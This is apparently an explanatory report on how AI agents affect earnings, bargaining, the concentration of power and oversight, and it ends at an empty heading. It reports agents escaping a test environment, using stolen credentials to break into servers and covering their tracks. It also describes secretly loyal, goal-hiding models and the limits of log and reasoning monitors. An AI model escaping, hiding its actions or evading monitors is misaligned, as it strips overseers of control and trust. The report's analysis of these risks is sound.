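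How much the least skilled workers gain from AI depends mainly on what else the AI could be doing. AI that can only assist has no other use, so competition drives its price to zero. A worker who can't solve any problems can pass them all to an AI that solves 85 per cent, and keep the full $85 this earns. If the same AI could also work alone, it would earn $85 per job without the worker. Helping the worker takes half a job's worth of its time, which would then cost $42.50 and leave the worker with $42.50.

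The least knowledgeable workers lose most from a weak AI that can work alone, because the best experts stop working with human teams and direct AI agents instead. In one example, the least knowledgeable worker had a helper who could solve 76 per cent of problems before AI, but afterwards had one who could solve only 53 per cent.

People who know exactly as much as an AI that can work alone always lose income. Someone who can solve 85 per cent of problems earned about $100 before AI. Once a firm can rent an equally good AI agent for $85, that person earns $85 too.

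In the model, total output is always higher when AI can work alone, so limiting what agents may do would make earnings more equal but reduce output. Ide and Talamàs think the model helps explain why weaker workers often gain most in experiments with assistants, while firms advertise fewer entry-level jobs. The experiments test AI as an assistant, but firms may already be treating it as a basic worker.

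Most real systems fall somewhere between the two extremes. If AI could solve every problem, even top experts would lose, contrary to the prediction that they gain. If there were more computing power than work to do, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI would be unemployed.

The earnings in the table also leave out the owners of computing power. In an earlier version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs (2024) found that advanced AI could create firms larger than any before, each with one person supervising agents. One expert could direct about 13 agents if each solves 85 per cent of its problems, or 200 if each solves 99 per cent. But the expert would earn $200 in both cases, and the rest of the firm's much larger output would go to whoever owned the computing power.

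### Do coding agents favour experienced developers?

Software development is a good place to test these predictions because developers were among the first to use agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically decided what to do, and Claude decided how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction.

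This fits the idea that knowledgeable people gain more from agents, but it is weak evidence. Experts may bring tasks that are easier to hand over in a single instruction, and work per instruction doesn't measure how much the agent improves someone's work. Chen and Stratton's study of firms that bought coding tools compared senior engineers with others more directly and found no clear difference. It is too early to say that coding agents favour experienced developers, but these studies don't show the clear advantage for novices that many trials of assistants found.

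Agents may make it less important to be good at writing prompts. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) tested AI models on 40 statistical programming tasks. Some versions only wrote the code, as a chatbot would, while others could also run and correct it, as an agent would. For the two models named in the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, working as an agent raised the success rate from 79 to 97 per cent. Including an example in the prompt made less difference to the agent than to the chatbot, so people who left it out were at less of a disadvantage when using the agent.

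But users still benefit from knowing the subject. In another version of the paper, Galiani and colleagues report that the agent removed almost all the failures where the code broke or left out results, but only about half of those where the code ran and gave a wrong answer. Someone who can recognise an implausible result will catch more of the remaining errors.

Agents have also increased the code people write by much more than the software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Coding activity rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete lines of code, by 140 per cent once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180 per cent with autonomous ones. According to Quartz (2026), the interactive agents led to 741 per cent more lines of code but only 20 per cent more releases. The paper also found moderately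 more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in overall app use.

They attribute this to human bottlenecks, such as the time people need to review code. By their estimate, AI is a poor substitute for human effort. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and count equally, their estimate implies that output is

1/∛(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³).

Doubling AI effort raises output by 21 per cent, but even unlimited AI effort can't raise it by more than 26 per cent. These figures assume equal weights, but if the general pattern is right, a developer with 100 agents may release little more than one with 10, unless the first developer is also better at deciding what to build or has colleagues to share the reviewing.

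### Agents that bargain with each other

When agents bargain, one user's gain can be another's loss. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for personal belongings that the company ran among its staff in December 2025. Each of the 69 participants had $100 to spend and a Claude agent to buy and sell for them. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and how. The agents then negotiated without human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods afterward.

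Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku, and paid $2.45 less when it was the buyer. These are large differences in a market where the average price was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus was.

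People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. People who can't tell that a weak agent is costing them money have little reason to pay for a better one, which could make the gap last longer.

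The market was small and friendly, and Anthropic sells the model that got better prices. The price advantage also depends on the other side having a weaker agent. If everyone switched to Opus, sellers couldn't all gain $2.68 while buyers all saved $2.45 on the same items.

Agents can also find deals that leave both sides better off. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Players valued the colours differently, so a well-chosen trade could benefit both sides. In different rounds, the same AI could recommend trades, comment on a player's own proposals or trade on the player's behalf. The groups' total gains rose clearly only when the AI could trade for players. In those rounds, even players who traded without its help had 21.6 per cent higher gains, because other players' agents offered them better trades.

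Most people still didn't want to give up control. When asked which kind of help they preferred, 44 per cent chose recommendations and only 19 per cent chose an agent that would trade for them. Players who received recommendations often changed or ignored good ones.

### Does the model matter more than the instructions?

If results depend mainly on the model, people who can pay for the best agent will have an advantage, but if results depend mainly on the instructions, the advantage will go to people who are good at writing them. Two studies of bargaining seem to disagree about which matters more.

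In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota. The seller could sell elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and could test them as often as they liked. Their bonus grew with the money their agents won. Other participants negotiated without agents under the same rules.

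Although everyone had the same goal, the agents' results varied at least as much as those of human negotiators. In his slides on the study, Imas reports that the wording of the instructions explained about 63 per cent of the variation and the writers' personal characteristics about 17 per cent, even though the agents knew nothing about the writers. He also reports that better models made "not much of a difference". Imas and colleagues call skill at getting an agent to pursue one's own goals *machine fluency*, and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

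In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining difference could have been chance.

The studies gave people different amounts of control over their agents. In the car study, people wrote a full strategy and could rehearse it. In Anthropic's study, staff gave a short interview, and the company turned their answers into instructions. This probably hid much of the difference in how well people instruct an AI. The asking price is also an instruction, so adjusting for it may have removed part of the effect Anthropic was looking for. But some people may have asked for more simply because their items were better.

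The studies also measured different things. A better model can earn people more on average even if it accounts for little of the variation in prices. For example, if half the sellers had Opus and half had Haiku, and prices for the same item otherwise varied with a standard deviation of $5, the $2.68 advantage would explain only about 7 per cent of the total variation in prices.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) varied the model and the instructions in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. One instruction told the agents how much a delay would cost them. Differences in this instruction accounted for 90 per cent of the variation the experiment produced in how the two sides split the gains.

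The choice of model mattered too, but a stronger model did not always win a larger share. Against the same seller, a buyer using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 37.9 per cent of the gains, while one using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent. But the best of Alibaba's Qwen models kept only 27 per cent when it sold to models from other companies, less than any of its rivals. Stronger models were much better at avoiding contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest group of models accepted such contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest.

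Both the model and the instructions can therefore matter, and each study's results give more weight to whichever it varied. An advantage from good instructions may be easier to copy, since people can share prompts for free, while a better model costs money with each use. Contests are one way good prompts can spread. According to MIT Sloan, people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for a competition in which agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, and some classic principles of human negotiation worked for the agents too.

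### What thousands of agents can add

Budget matters most when people want to run many agents at once. If OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem cost several million dollars in computing, each of its roughly 10,000 agents cost only a few hundred dollars, which many people could afford. Very few could pay for all of them. If all the agents had run for the full 88 hours of the search, they would have worked about 880,000 hours in total, as much as 440 people working full time for a year.

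Simple uses of agents are much cheaper. OpenAI lets people on its free plan use Codex. In the statistical programming study, an agent cost 3.1 to 5.0 times as much to run as a chatbot, but Galiani and colleagues calculated that each additional correct answer cost between $0.02 and $1.13, depending on the model. Sharp and colleagues expect basic agents to become widely available, but access to the most valuable uses to remain unequal because better models and large teams of agents cost more.

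How much a larger team helps depends on how hard the problem is. If each agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, 10 agents have about a 10 per cent chance of solving it, 100 agents have a 63 per cent chance, and 1,000 are almost certain to succeed. Another 9,000 agents would add almost nothing. But if each agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance, a team of 100 will solve the problem about 1 per cent of the time, while a team of 10,000 will solve it 63 per cent of the time. Large budgets therefore bring the biggest advantage on very hard problems, provided someone can tell which answer is right, which is easier for a mathematical proof than for a business plan.

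Similar agents add less because they tend to try the same things and make the same mistakes. If 1,000 agents explored only as many different approaches as 50 independent ones, their chance of solving the easier problem would fall from nearly 100 per cent to 39 per cent. Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that mixed groups of agents can outperform larger groups of similar ones. Someone with a modest budget and a varied team of agents could therefore sometimes keep up with a much bigger spender.

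Falling prices let people run more agents, but don't by themselves close the gap in how many each can run. Whatever an agent costs, a company with $5 million can rent 10,000 times as many as a person with $500. Lower prices help the person catch up in results only when the company's additional agents contribute less than its first ones did.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give users more control because a supplier can't withdraw or change a copy that someone already has. But users still need computing power and engineers to run these models well, which favours large organisations. Open-weight models also don't give outsiders access to the models that AI companies keep for themselves.

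Even a very good agent needs access to other companies' systems to get much done. Cloud providers, software platforms and banks can decide which agents connect to their services and on what terms. A small firm might run an excellent free model and still lose business to a competitor whose agent can place orders, check stock and make payments.

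## Does AI concentrate influence in a few people?

A few organisations can use AI models that nobody else can, but there is little sign so far that AI has given a few people much more political power. Most arguments that it will do so concern AI far more capable than today's. Other writers expect the opposite, because hundreds of millions of people can now get help that once only the rich could afford.

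### From capability to power

Being able to do more gives people power over others only if others don't share the advantage, they turn it into money, force, votes or belief, and it lasts longer than others need to respond.

Suppose a political party gets an AI that writes a persuasive personal letter to every voter. If the other parties have the same AI, the letters may cancel each other out, much as student debaters gained nothing from ChatGPT when their opponents also had it. If voters throw the letters away, the party gains no votes. If the election is a year away and the other parties can copy the AI within a month, the advantage will be gone by polling day.

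How much time others have to respond to a leader in AI depends partly on how fast technology is changing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which the events of the past hundred years happen in ten. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would not think any faster, and elections and court cases would take as long as they do today. A three-month lead in AI would then matter about as much as a lead of two and a half years does now. The paper forecasts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably speed up technology by this much or more.

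### Whom AI might amplify

Three groups of people might gain influence from AI, and the evidence about each is very different.

| Group | What AI might add | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gifted individuals | More and better work per person | Experiments in which people use the same tool |
| Owners of computing power and capital | Income, and work they can buy without hiring anyone | Company accounts and economic models |
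| Heads of governments and AI companies | Work done without staff who might refuse | Historical comparisons and imagined scenarios |

The experiments with a fixed task are evidence only about gifted individuals, and they measure output, not influence. If novices gain most from a writing assistant, that is a reason to doubt that talented writers will pull ahead of them, but it isn't evidence about whether the owner of a data centre gains influence over a parliament. Very talented people could become rich through the superstar effect, or by running better agents than their competitors, without anyone having to obey them.

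The groups overlap. The founder of an AI company may be a gifted researcher, own a large part of the company and decide who can use its best model.

### Coups that need few people

Leaders have always needed other people's cooperation, and advanced AI could remove that need. This is the central argument of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to enforce orders, officials to carry them out and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse, delay or warn others.

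A coup is harder to keep secret when it needs more people. If each person who knows about the plan has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, and they act independently, the chance that it stays secret is roughly 90 per cent with 10 people, 37 per cent with 100, and 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. Real conspirators influence one another, so these figures are only rough, but a plot that needs fewer people is still much easier to hide. If AI systems could do the work of 990 people in a 1,000-person plot, its leader would need only 10 people.

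This assumes that the AI systems would go along with the plot. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so perhaps nearly all or nearly none would refuse. Much would therefore depend on how a few people had trained the model.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways the training could go wrong. In one scenario, an army facing a hostile rival buys robots in a hurry. Its suppliers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In another, the chief executive of an AI company orders the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to that executive. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, and eventually a government puts one of them in charge of weapons. A few people could also keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons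 design.

Even AI that reliably does what its developers intend could help one person seize power, because the developers could intend it to obey that person. A plotter would not have to automate a whole army. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army stood aside.

All of this is a forecast. Forethought describes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers, and acknowledges that this is far beyond what existed in 2025. Secret loyalty has the most experimental support, since researchers have built demonstration models that hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them. But the researchers planted those goals themselves, and finding a loyalty that someone else has hidden is a different problem.

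When Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Hadshar for a podcast by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she raised the objection that armies are slow to buy new technology. Hadshar replied that the slowness worries her more, because an army with little practice in checking AI might then have to adopt it quickly in a crisis. She noted that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. And if one supplier were far ahead, its own systems might be the only ones good enough to check its products. These are good reasons not to rely on slow procurement, though they don't show how likely a rush is.

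### Slower routes through wealth and confusion

Hadshar puts more weight than Davidson does on gradual changes that nobody would call a coup. For example, money could buy much more influence than it does now. A billionaire today can't easily turn money into labor, because people have particular skills, may dislike the job and become harder to manage in large numbers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. If AI could do all that work, a rich person could pay for more copies of the AI and use the proceeds to pay for even more.

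At the extreme, one country or company might outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose the leader has a share *x* of world output and grows at a rate *g* a year while everyone else grows at a rate *r*. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at *x*/(1 − *x*) and has to reach 99 for the leader to produce 99 per cent of the total. The number of years this takes is

ln(99(1 − *x*)/*x*) ÷ ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*)).

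| Leader's starting share | Leader's growth a year | Everyone else's growth a year | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 3% | 87 |
| 25% | 30% | 3% | 24 |
| 25% | 100% | 3% | 9 |
| 1% | 30% | 3% | 39 |

No country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Even with growth of 30 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary, the rest of the world would have decades to copy the technology, tax the leader or refuse to trade with it. Economic growth could therefore produce this kind of dominance only if it were extremely fast or others failed to react.

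People might fail to react if they did not understand what was happening. Hadshar worries that technology could change too fast for most people to follow, and that powerful people could deliberately add to the confusion. Many people may also come to rely on AI advisers that are slightly biased towards the companies that built them. In her illustration, the United States still holds elections, but political parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI. Voters, most of whom have no job, pick whoever promises the largest payments, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

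80,000 Hours calls this loss of public understanding the least studied route to concentrated power. It is also one of the hardest to test, since people who have been misled would not know to say so in a survey.

### When a state no longer needs its workers

Most adults can sell or withhold their labour, and a government that depends on their taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Hadshar argues that people would lose this leverage if AI did nearly all valuable work and AI companies paid nearly all the taxes.

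AI's effect on a government's incentives depends on where the government's revenue comes from. Suppose a new policy would raise what the government collects from AI companies by 5 per cent, but make everyone else poorer and cut what they pay by 10 per cent. If AI companies provide 30 per cent of revenue, the policy cuts total revenue by 5.5 per cent (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 10). If they provide 90 per cent, it raises total revenue by 3.5 per cent. A government that cared only about revenue would adopt the policy, at other people's expense, once AI companies provided more than two thirds of its revenue.

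Countries with large oil revenues offer a real-world comparison. Hadshar puts oil's share of government revenue at roughly 30 per cent in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is a stable democracy, and the others are not. One explanation is that Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, in which case today's democracies might also cope with a large influx of money from AI. Another is that Norway never came to depend on oil as heavily as the others did. Both explanations fit, and there are too few countries to tell which is right.

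Qureshi objected that people can have political power without being economically useful. Pensioners and the unemployed vote, and it is hard to imagine Americans accepting the loss of that right. Hadshar agreed that people would probably keep the vote, but doubted that their votes would still decide much. She also expected governments to share some of the wealth, but people who live on state payments can't threaten to strike if the payments stop.

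Nothing like this has happened yet. Recent labour market studies found fewer openings for some young Americans but almost no change in total employment or pay, so most workers can still withhold labour their employers need. Hadshar herself told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its current level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

### The case that ordinary people gain first

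In *Power to the people* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that language models had reversed the usual order in which technology spreads. Electricity, computers and satellite navigation began with governments or armies, then reached companies and finally individuals. ChatGPT reached individuals almost at once, and 400 million people were using it every week when Karpathy wrote.

He gave several reasons why ordinary people benefited more than organisations. A language model could answer questions on almost any subject, though not with full reliability. That range was very useful to someone who was an expert in one subject at most and could now read a contract or write a simple app. A large company already employed lawyers and programmers, so the same model made it only a little better at what it could already do. Companies also had old computer systems, security rules and office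 politics to deal with, and a single invented fact could do them serious harm.

These reasons depended on AI being broad but shallow, so they have weakened as models have got better at expert work. By June 2026, OpenAI's business customers were far more likely than its individual customers to use its Codex agent.

Karpathy thought the benefits might not stay evenly spread. He pointed out that in 2025 Bill Gates used the same GPT-4o as everyone else, because no amount of money could buy a better one. But "the moment money can buy dramatically better ChatGPT, things change", he wrote. He expected the advantage money could buy to grow through developments such as longer training, more computing time for each answer and combining many attempts. Distillation, or training a small, cheap model to imitate a large one, would reduce that advantage.

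### Can money buy better AI in 2026?

People with more money can now buy much more AI, though not always a better model. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites OpenAI figures on how much AI the company's own researchers use. By August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay, or more than $150,000 a year over 250 working days.

Some AI capabilities are not for sale to the public. In September, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model but would at first limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's staff had been using Astra before customers could. Liberty reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage in that period, and that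 it let the company bring some plans forward by six months. He has an obvious interest in praising the product, but his claim fits with how heavily OpenAI's staff use agents.

Anthropic's staff have also had more capable models than its customers have. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from the AI evaluator METR to compare the models available to most Anthropic employees with those available to the public. From late February to late September 2026, the employees' models scored about 5 points higher on average on an index of AI capability.

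People without much money are not falling ever further behind, though. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match the best proprietary models' scores. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The delay is longer for hacking, at six to seven months according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology.

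So the equality that Karpathy described no longer holds for the best models, while models that were the best a few months ago keep getting cheaper. For help with a tax form or a school essay, the difference between the newest model and one from a few months ago probably matters little. It matters much more when people compete directly, or when being first is enough to win. If a company uses a new model to find a valuable drug and patents it, competitors who get an equally good model three months later can't patent the same drug.

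### Agents for customers and citizens

Cheap agents could also make it easier for many people to act together. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help that rich people get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could compare contracts, negotiate a price or challenge an unfair charge. Agents working for different people could also discover that their users have the same problem, then help them complain or leave together.

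Suppose a phone company overcharges 100,000 customers by $12 each. Complaining takes an hour, which most customers value at more than $12, so hardly anyone complains and the company keeps most of the $1.2 million. If an AI agent can make the complaint for 50 cents, complaining becomes worthwhile, and the company might have to pay the money back. But the company can use agents too, perhaps to dispute every claim, so customers still need a regulator or court that will enforce the rules.

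A company may also be able to block its customers' agents. Amazon, WhatsApp and other businesses restrict automated access in their terms of service, and an executive at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access. Amazon has also sued the AI company Perplexity, and Pattison and colleagues see a legal standard emerging in that case under which an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from its user. If courts widely adopt that standard, a platform could stop its customers from using agents to bargain with it.

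The argument that agents will spread power is also mostly a forecast. People already use agents to search and buy things, but Pattison and colleagues don't present evidence that agents have shifted the balance of power between users and large companies.

### Bigger machines and fewer owners

Boaz Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, fears in *All Watched Over* that AI technology itself favours large, central systems. He compares today's AI with the huge IBM computers of the 1960s, which many people saw as tools of big business and the military. A group of California hobbyists wanted small, cheap computers that would give individuals more freedom, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

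Developers have reason to build ever larger data centres because AI models improve with more computing power and data, a pattern described by scaling laws. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Very few organisations could afford either amount. Barak worries that those few could capture all the economic value that AI produces, or that people could hand too much control to the AI itself.

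Barak's argument is convincing about who can build the most capable models, but less so about everyday uses, because the same research that makes the best models larger also makes older levels of performance cheaper. An agent that disputes a phone bill only needs to be good enough to win. But if the phone company has a better agent, the level needed to win may keep rising. In the market Anthropic ran among its staff, people with the weaker model got worse prices and mostly did not notice.

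Barak calls concentration a possible "default path" that people, institutions and legislators can still choose to leave, and he does not think scaling determines the outcome.

### Weaknesses found with unreleased models

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government, which referred to the discoveries in a public warning on 2 December. The companies have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

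This is the clearest public example of a capability that only a few people have. Anyone who can break widely used encryption may be able to read other people's secrets or impersonate them, which could bring money or military advantage. The companies have not disclosed how much someone could do with their findings in practice.

The advantage may not stay exclusive, since researchers at two companies had already made such discoveries, and Anthropic and OpenAI warned that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Others can respond by adopting the newer standards that the US standards agency NIST designed to withstand quantum computers, which the weaknesses do not affect. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. Organisations that take longer to switch will remain exposed in the meantime.

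A few people at two companies and in one government decided who would learn about the discoveries and when, though nobody appears to have used them to gain power over anyone.

Anthropic had been much more open a few months earlier. In July 2026, it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack on a new digital signature scheme called HAWK and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so there was little reason for secrecy. The comparison suggests that the more dangerous a capability is, the better the reasons for letting only a few people have it, so careful companies may concentrate power without wanting to.

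The pattern could extend to whole models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff think their companies' internal models are too powerful to release safely. If the companies never release these models but keep using them, the gap between insiders and everyone else could grow. For this reason, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Brinton and Patel, 2026) argues that labs should release each model before using it to build the next. Barak accepts that the risks are real but warns that governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spies in the 1950s, to take away more freedom than was worthwhile.

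### One share with half the votes

A few people can control a leading AI company even if others own most of its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A company controlled by Anthropic's seven co-founders will own that share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes will be divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. This implies that four founders who agree can outvote all the public investors combined.

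The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, limits the founders' control by electing a majority of the board. It has seats for five trustees, whom Anthropic intends to be independent and have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz, however, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days.

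The special share gives its holders votes but no money. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake in Anthropic, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 per cent and still have a say over the controlling vote. The founders could therefore become much less rich without losing power, and a study of income or wealth would not show this.

Such arrangements are common and have little to do with AI. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share. This company is unusual because so much could depend on its decisions, including who gets to use its strongest models. But its share structure would give the founders great power over the public only if those models become as important as proponents of the concentration argument predict.

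### Rivals close behind

The best evidence against extreme concentration today is that no AI company is far ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index of AI capability, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another Anthropic model tied just behind them. A customer who dislikes one company's terms can go to another, and a company that finds something valuable has to expect its rivals to find it soon.

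These comparisons mainly cover publicly available models, so one company could have a larger lead with models it hasn't released. A lead could also grow if AI took over AI research, since the company with the best model would then improve fastest. One of the main disagreements about concentration is how strong this feedback will be. 80,000 Hours thinks it could be weak, which would let competitors catch up.

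It also gives other reasons why power might stay spread out. People who have power now, including voters and the press in democracies, will try to keep it if they can see what is happening. Someone who wanted to use AI to seize power would also have to trust the AI, which is risky if nobody can be sure that it will do what it is told.

Competition between companies gives less protection against a government. Forethought thinks a single leading AI project would make a coup much more likely, but it also warns that senior officials could misuse their position even with several equally capable companies. A government can buy from all of them or pressure them all at once. Both Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before they told the public.

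## What happens to oversight when a few people can do the work of many?

Oversight is other people's ability to see, question, refuse or reverse what a powerful person or system does. Some of it comes from a leader's own staff, and if AI agents take over the staff's work, there may be nobody left to object. Agents could provide part of this check, because they can log everything they do and developers can train them to refuse unlawful orders. But oversight would then depend on who trains the agents and who reads the logs.

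### How staff check their leaders

Suppose the head of a city's housing department wants to move the mayor's friends to the top of the waiting list. A clerk has to change the list, another official has to assign the flats, and an accountant will see the payments. Each of them can refuse, or delay by asking for the order in writing. They can tell an auditor or a journalist, or resign and leave their boss to explain why. Knowing this, the boss may never give the order.

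This check often fails. Employees may need the job or support the plan, and some see too little of it to realise anything is wrong. Officials can also use delays and leaks against a lawful policy they dislike. Refusing achieves little if the leader can easily find someone else to do the work, so AI agents could weaken employees' position before replacing any of them. If companies hire fewer juniors, and the people they keep lose skill by delegating to AI, fewer people will know the work well enough to spot an abuse.

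With AI agents that obeyed nobody else, the head of the housing department could change the list in seconds without any clerk or accountant knowing.

### What agents could do better

An agent can record every instruction it receives and every change it makes. Human staff rarely write down so much, and an investigator with a full log doesn't have to find a witness who is willing to talk. An agent also doesn't risk its income or career by refusing an order. Forethought suggests setting up AI systems to alert independent bodies if someone asks for help with a coup, so every office that used them would have a potential whistleblower.

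A log is useful only if it is accurate and the leader can't edit or hide it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks during that summer's hacks. Separate software that agents can't alter would therefore have to record what they do.

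Developers also monitor AI by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, write in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that this is becoming less dependable. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has called such monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

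### How much can one person read?

Even with a perfect log, one person cannot review all the work of a large number of agents. If 100 agents each produce 20 results a day and a careful review takes 10 minutes per result, reviewing all 2,000 results takes about 333 hours, or a day's work for about 42 people. One person reading for eight hours can review 48 results, or 2.4 per cent of the total.

Reviewing a random sample works well for common problems and badly for rare ones.

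| Bad results among the day's 2,000 | Chance that a random sample of 48 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 92% |

A manager who reads 48 results a day will soon notice if the agents are careless, but would probably miss a single deliberate change, such as a hidden way into a bank's computer system.

AI can help with the reading. If another model picks out the 100 most suspicious results, people need only about 17 hours to review them, so two or three reviewers could do the work of 42. This relies on the second model flagging what a person would have flagged. If it is a copy of the model that did the work, it may make the same mistakes or have the same hidden loyalty.

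Scientists are already finding that checking takes up more of their attention. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. They also reported a substantial need for ways to verify AI's output. These findings are self-reports, and the survey did not measure how many errors the scientists miss.

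The limit on how much one person can read affects leaders too. Someone with 100 agents must either employ reviewers, who will then know what the agents are doing, or trust work that nobody has read. A cautious plotter might therefore still need a fairly large staff, at least until AI reviewers become reliable.

### How far AI companies still depend on people

AI companies use agents more heavily than almost anyone, so they give an early indication of how many people leaders will still need. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), AI wrote most of the code at Google DeepMind in October 2026, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

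The company could need far fewer people even if the share of changes that need a person stayed the same. Suppose it makes 1,000 changes a day, and 88 per cent of them, or 880, need a person. If one engineer can guide 10 changes a day, the company needs 88 engineers. If better agents let one engineer guide 100, it needs only nine, and a leader can select nine people for loyalty much more easily than 88.

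The figure may also soon be out of date. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, rather than improving itself without people, as the term can suggest.

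### Three dismissals at OpenAI

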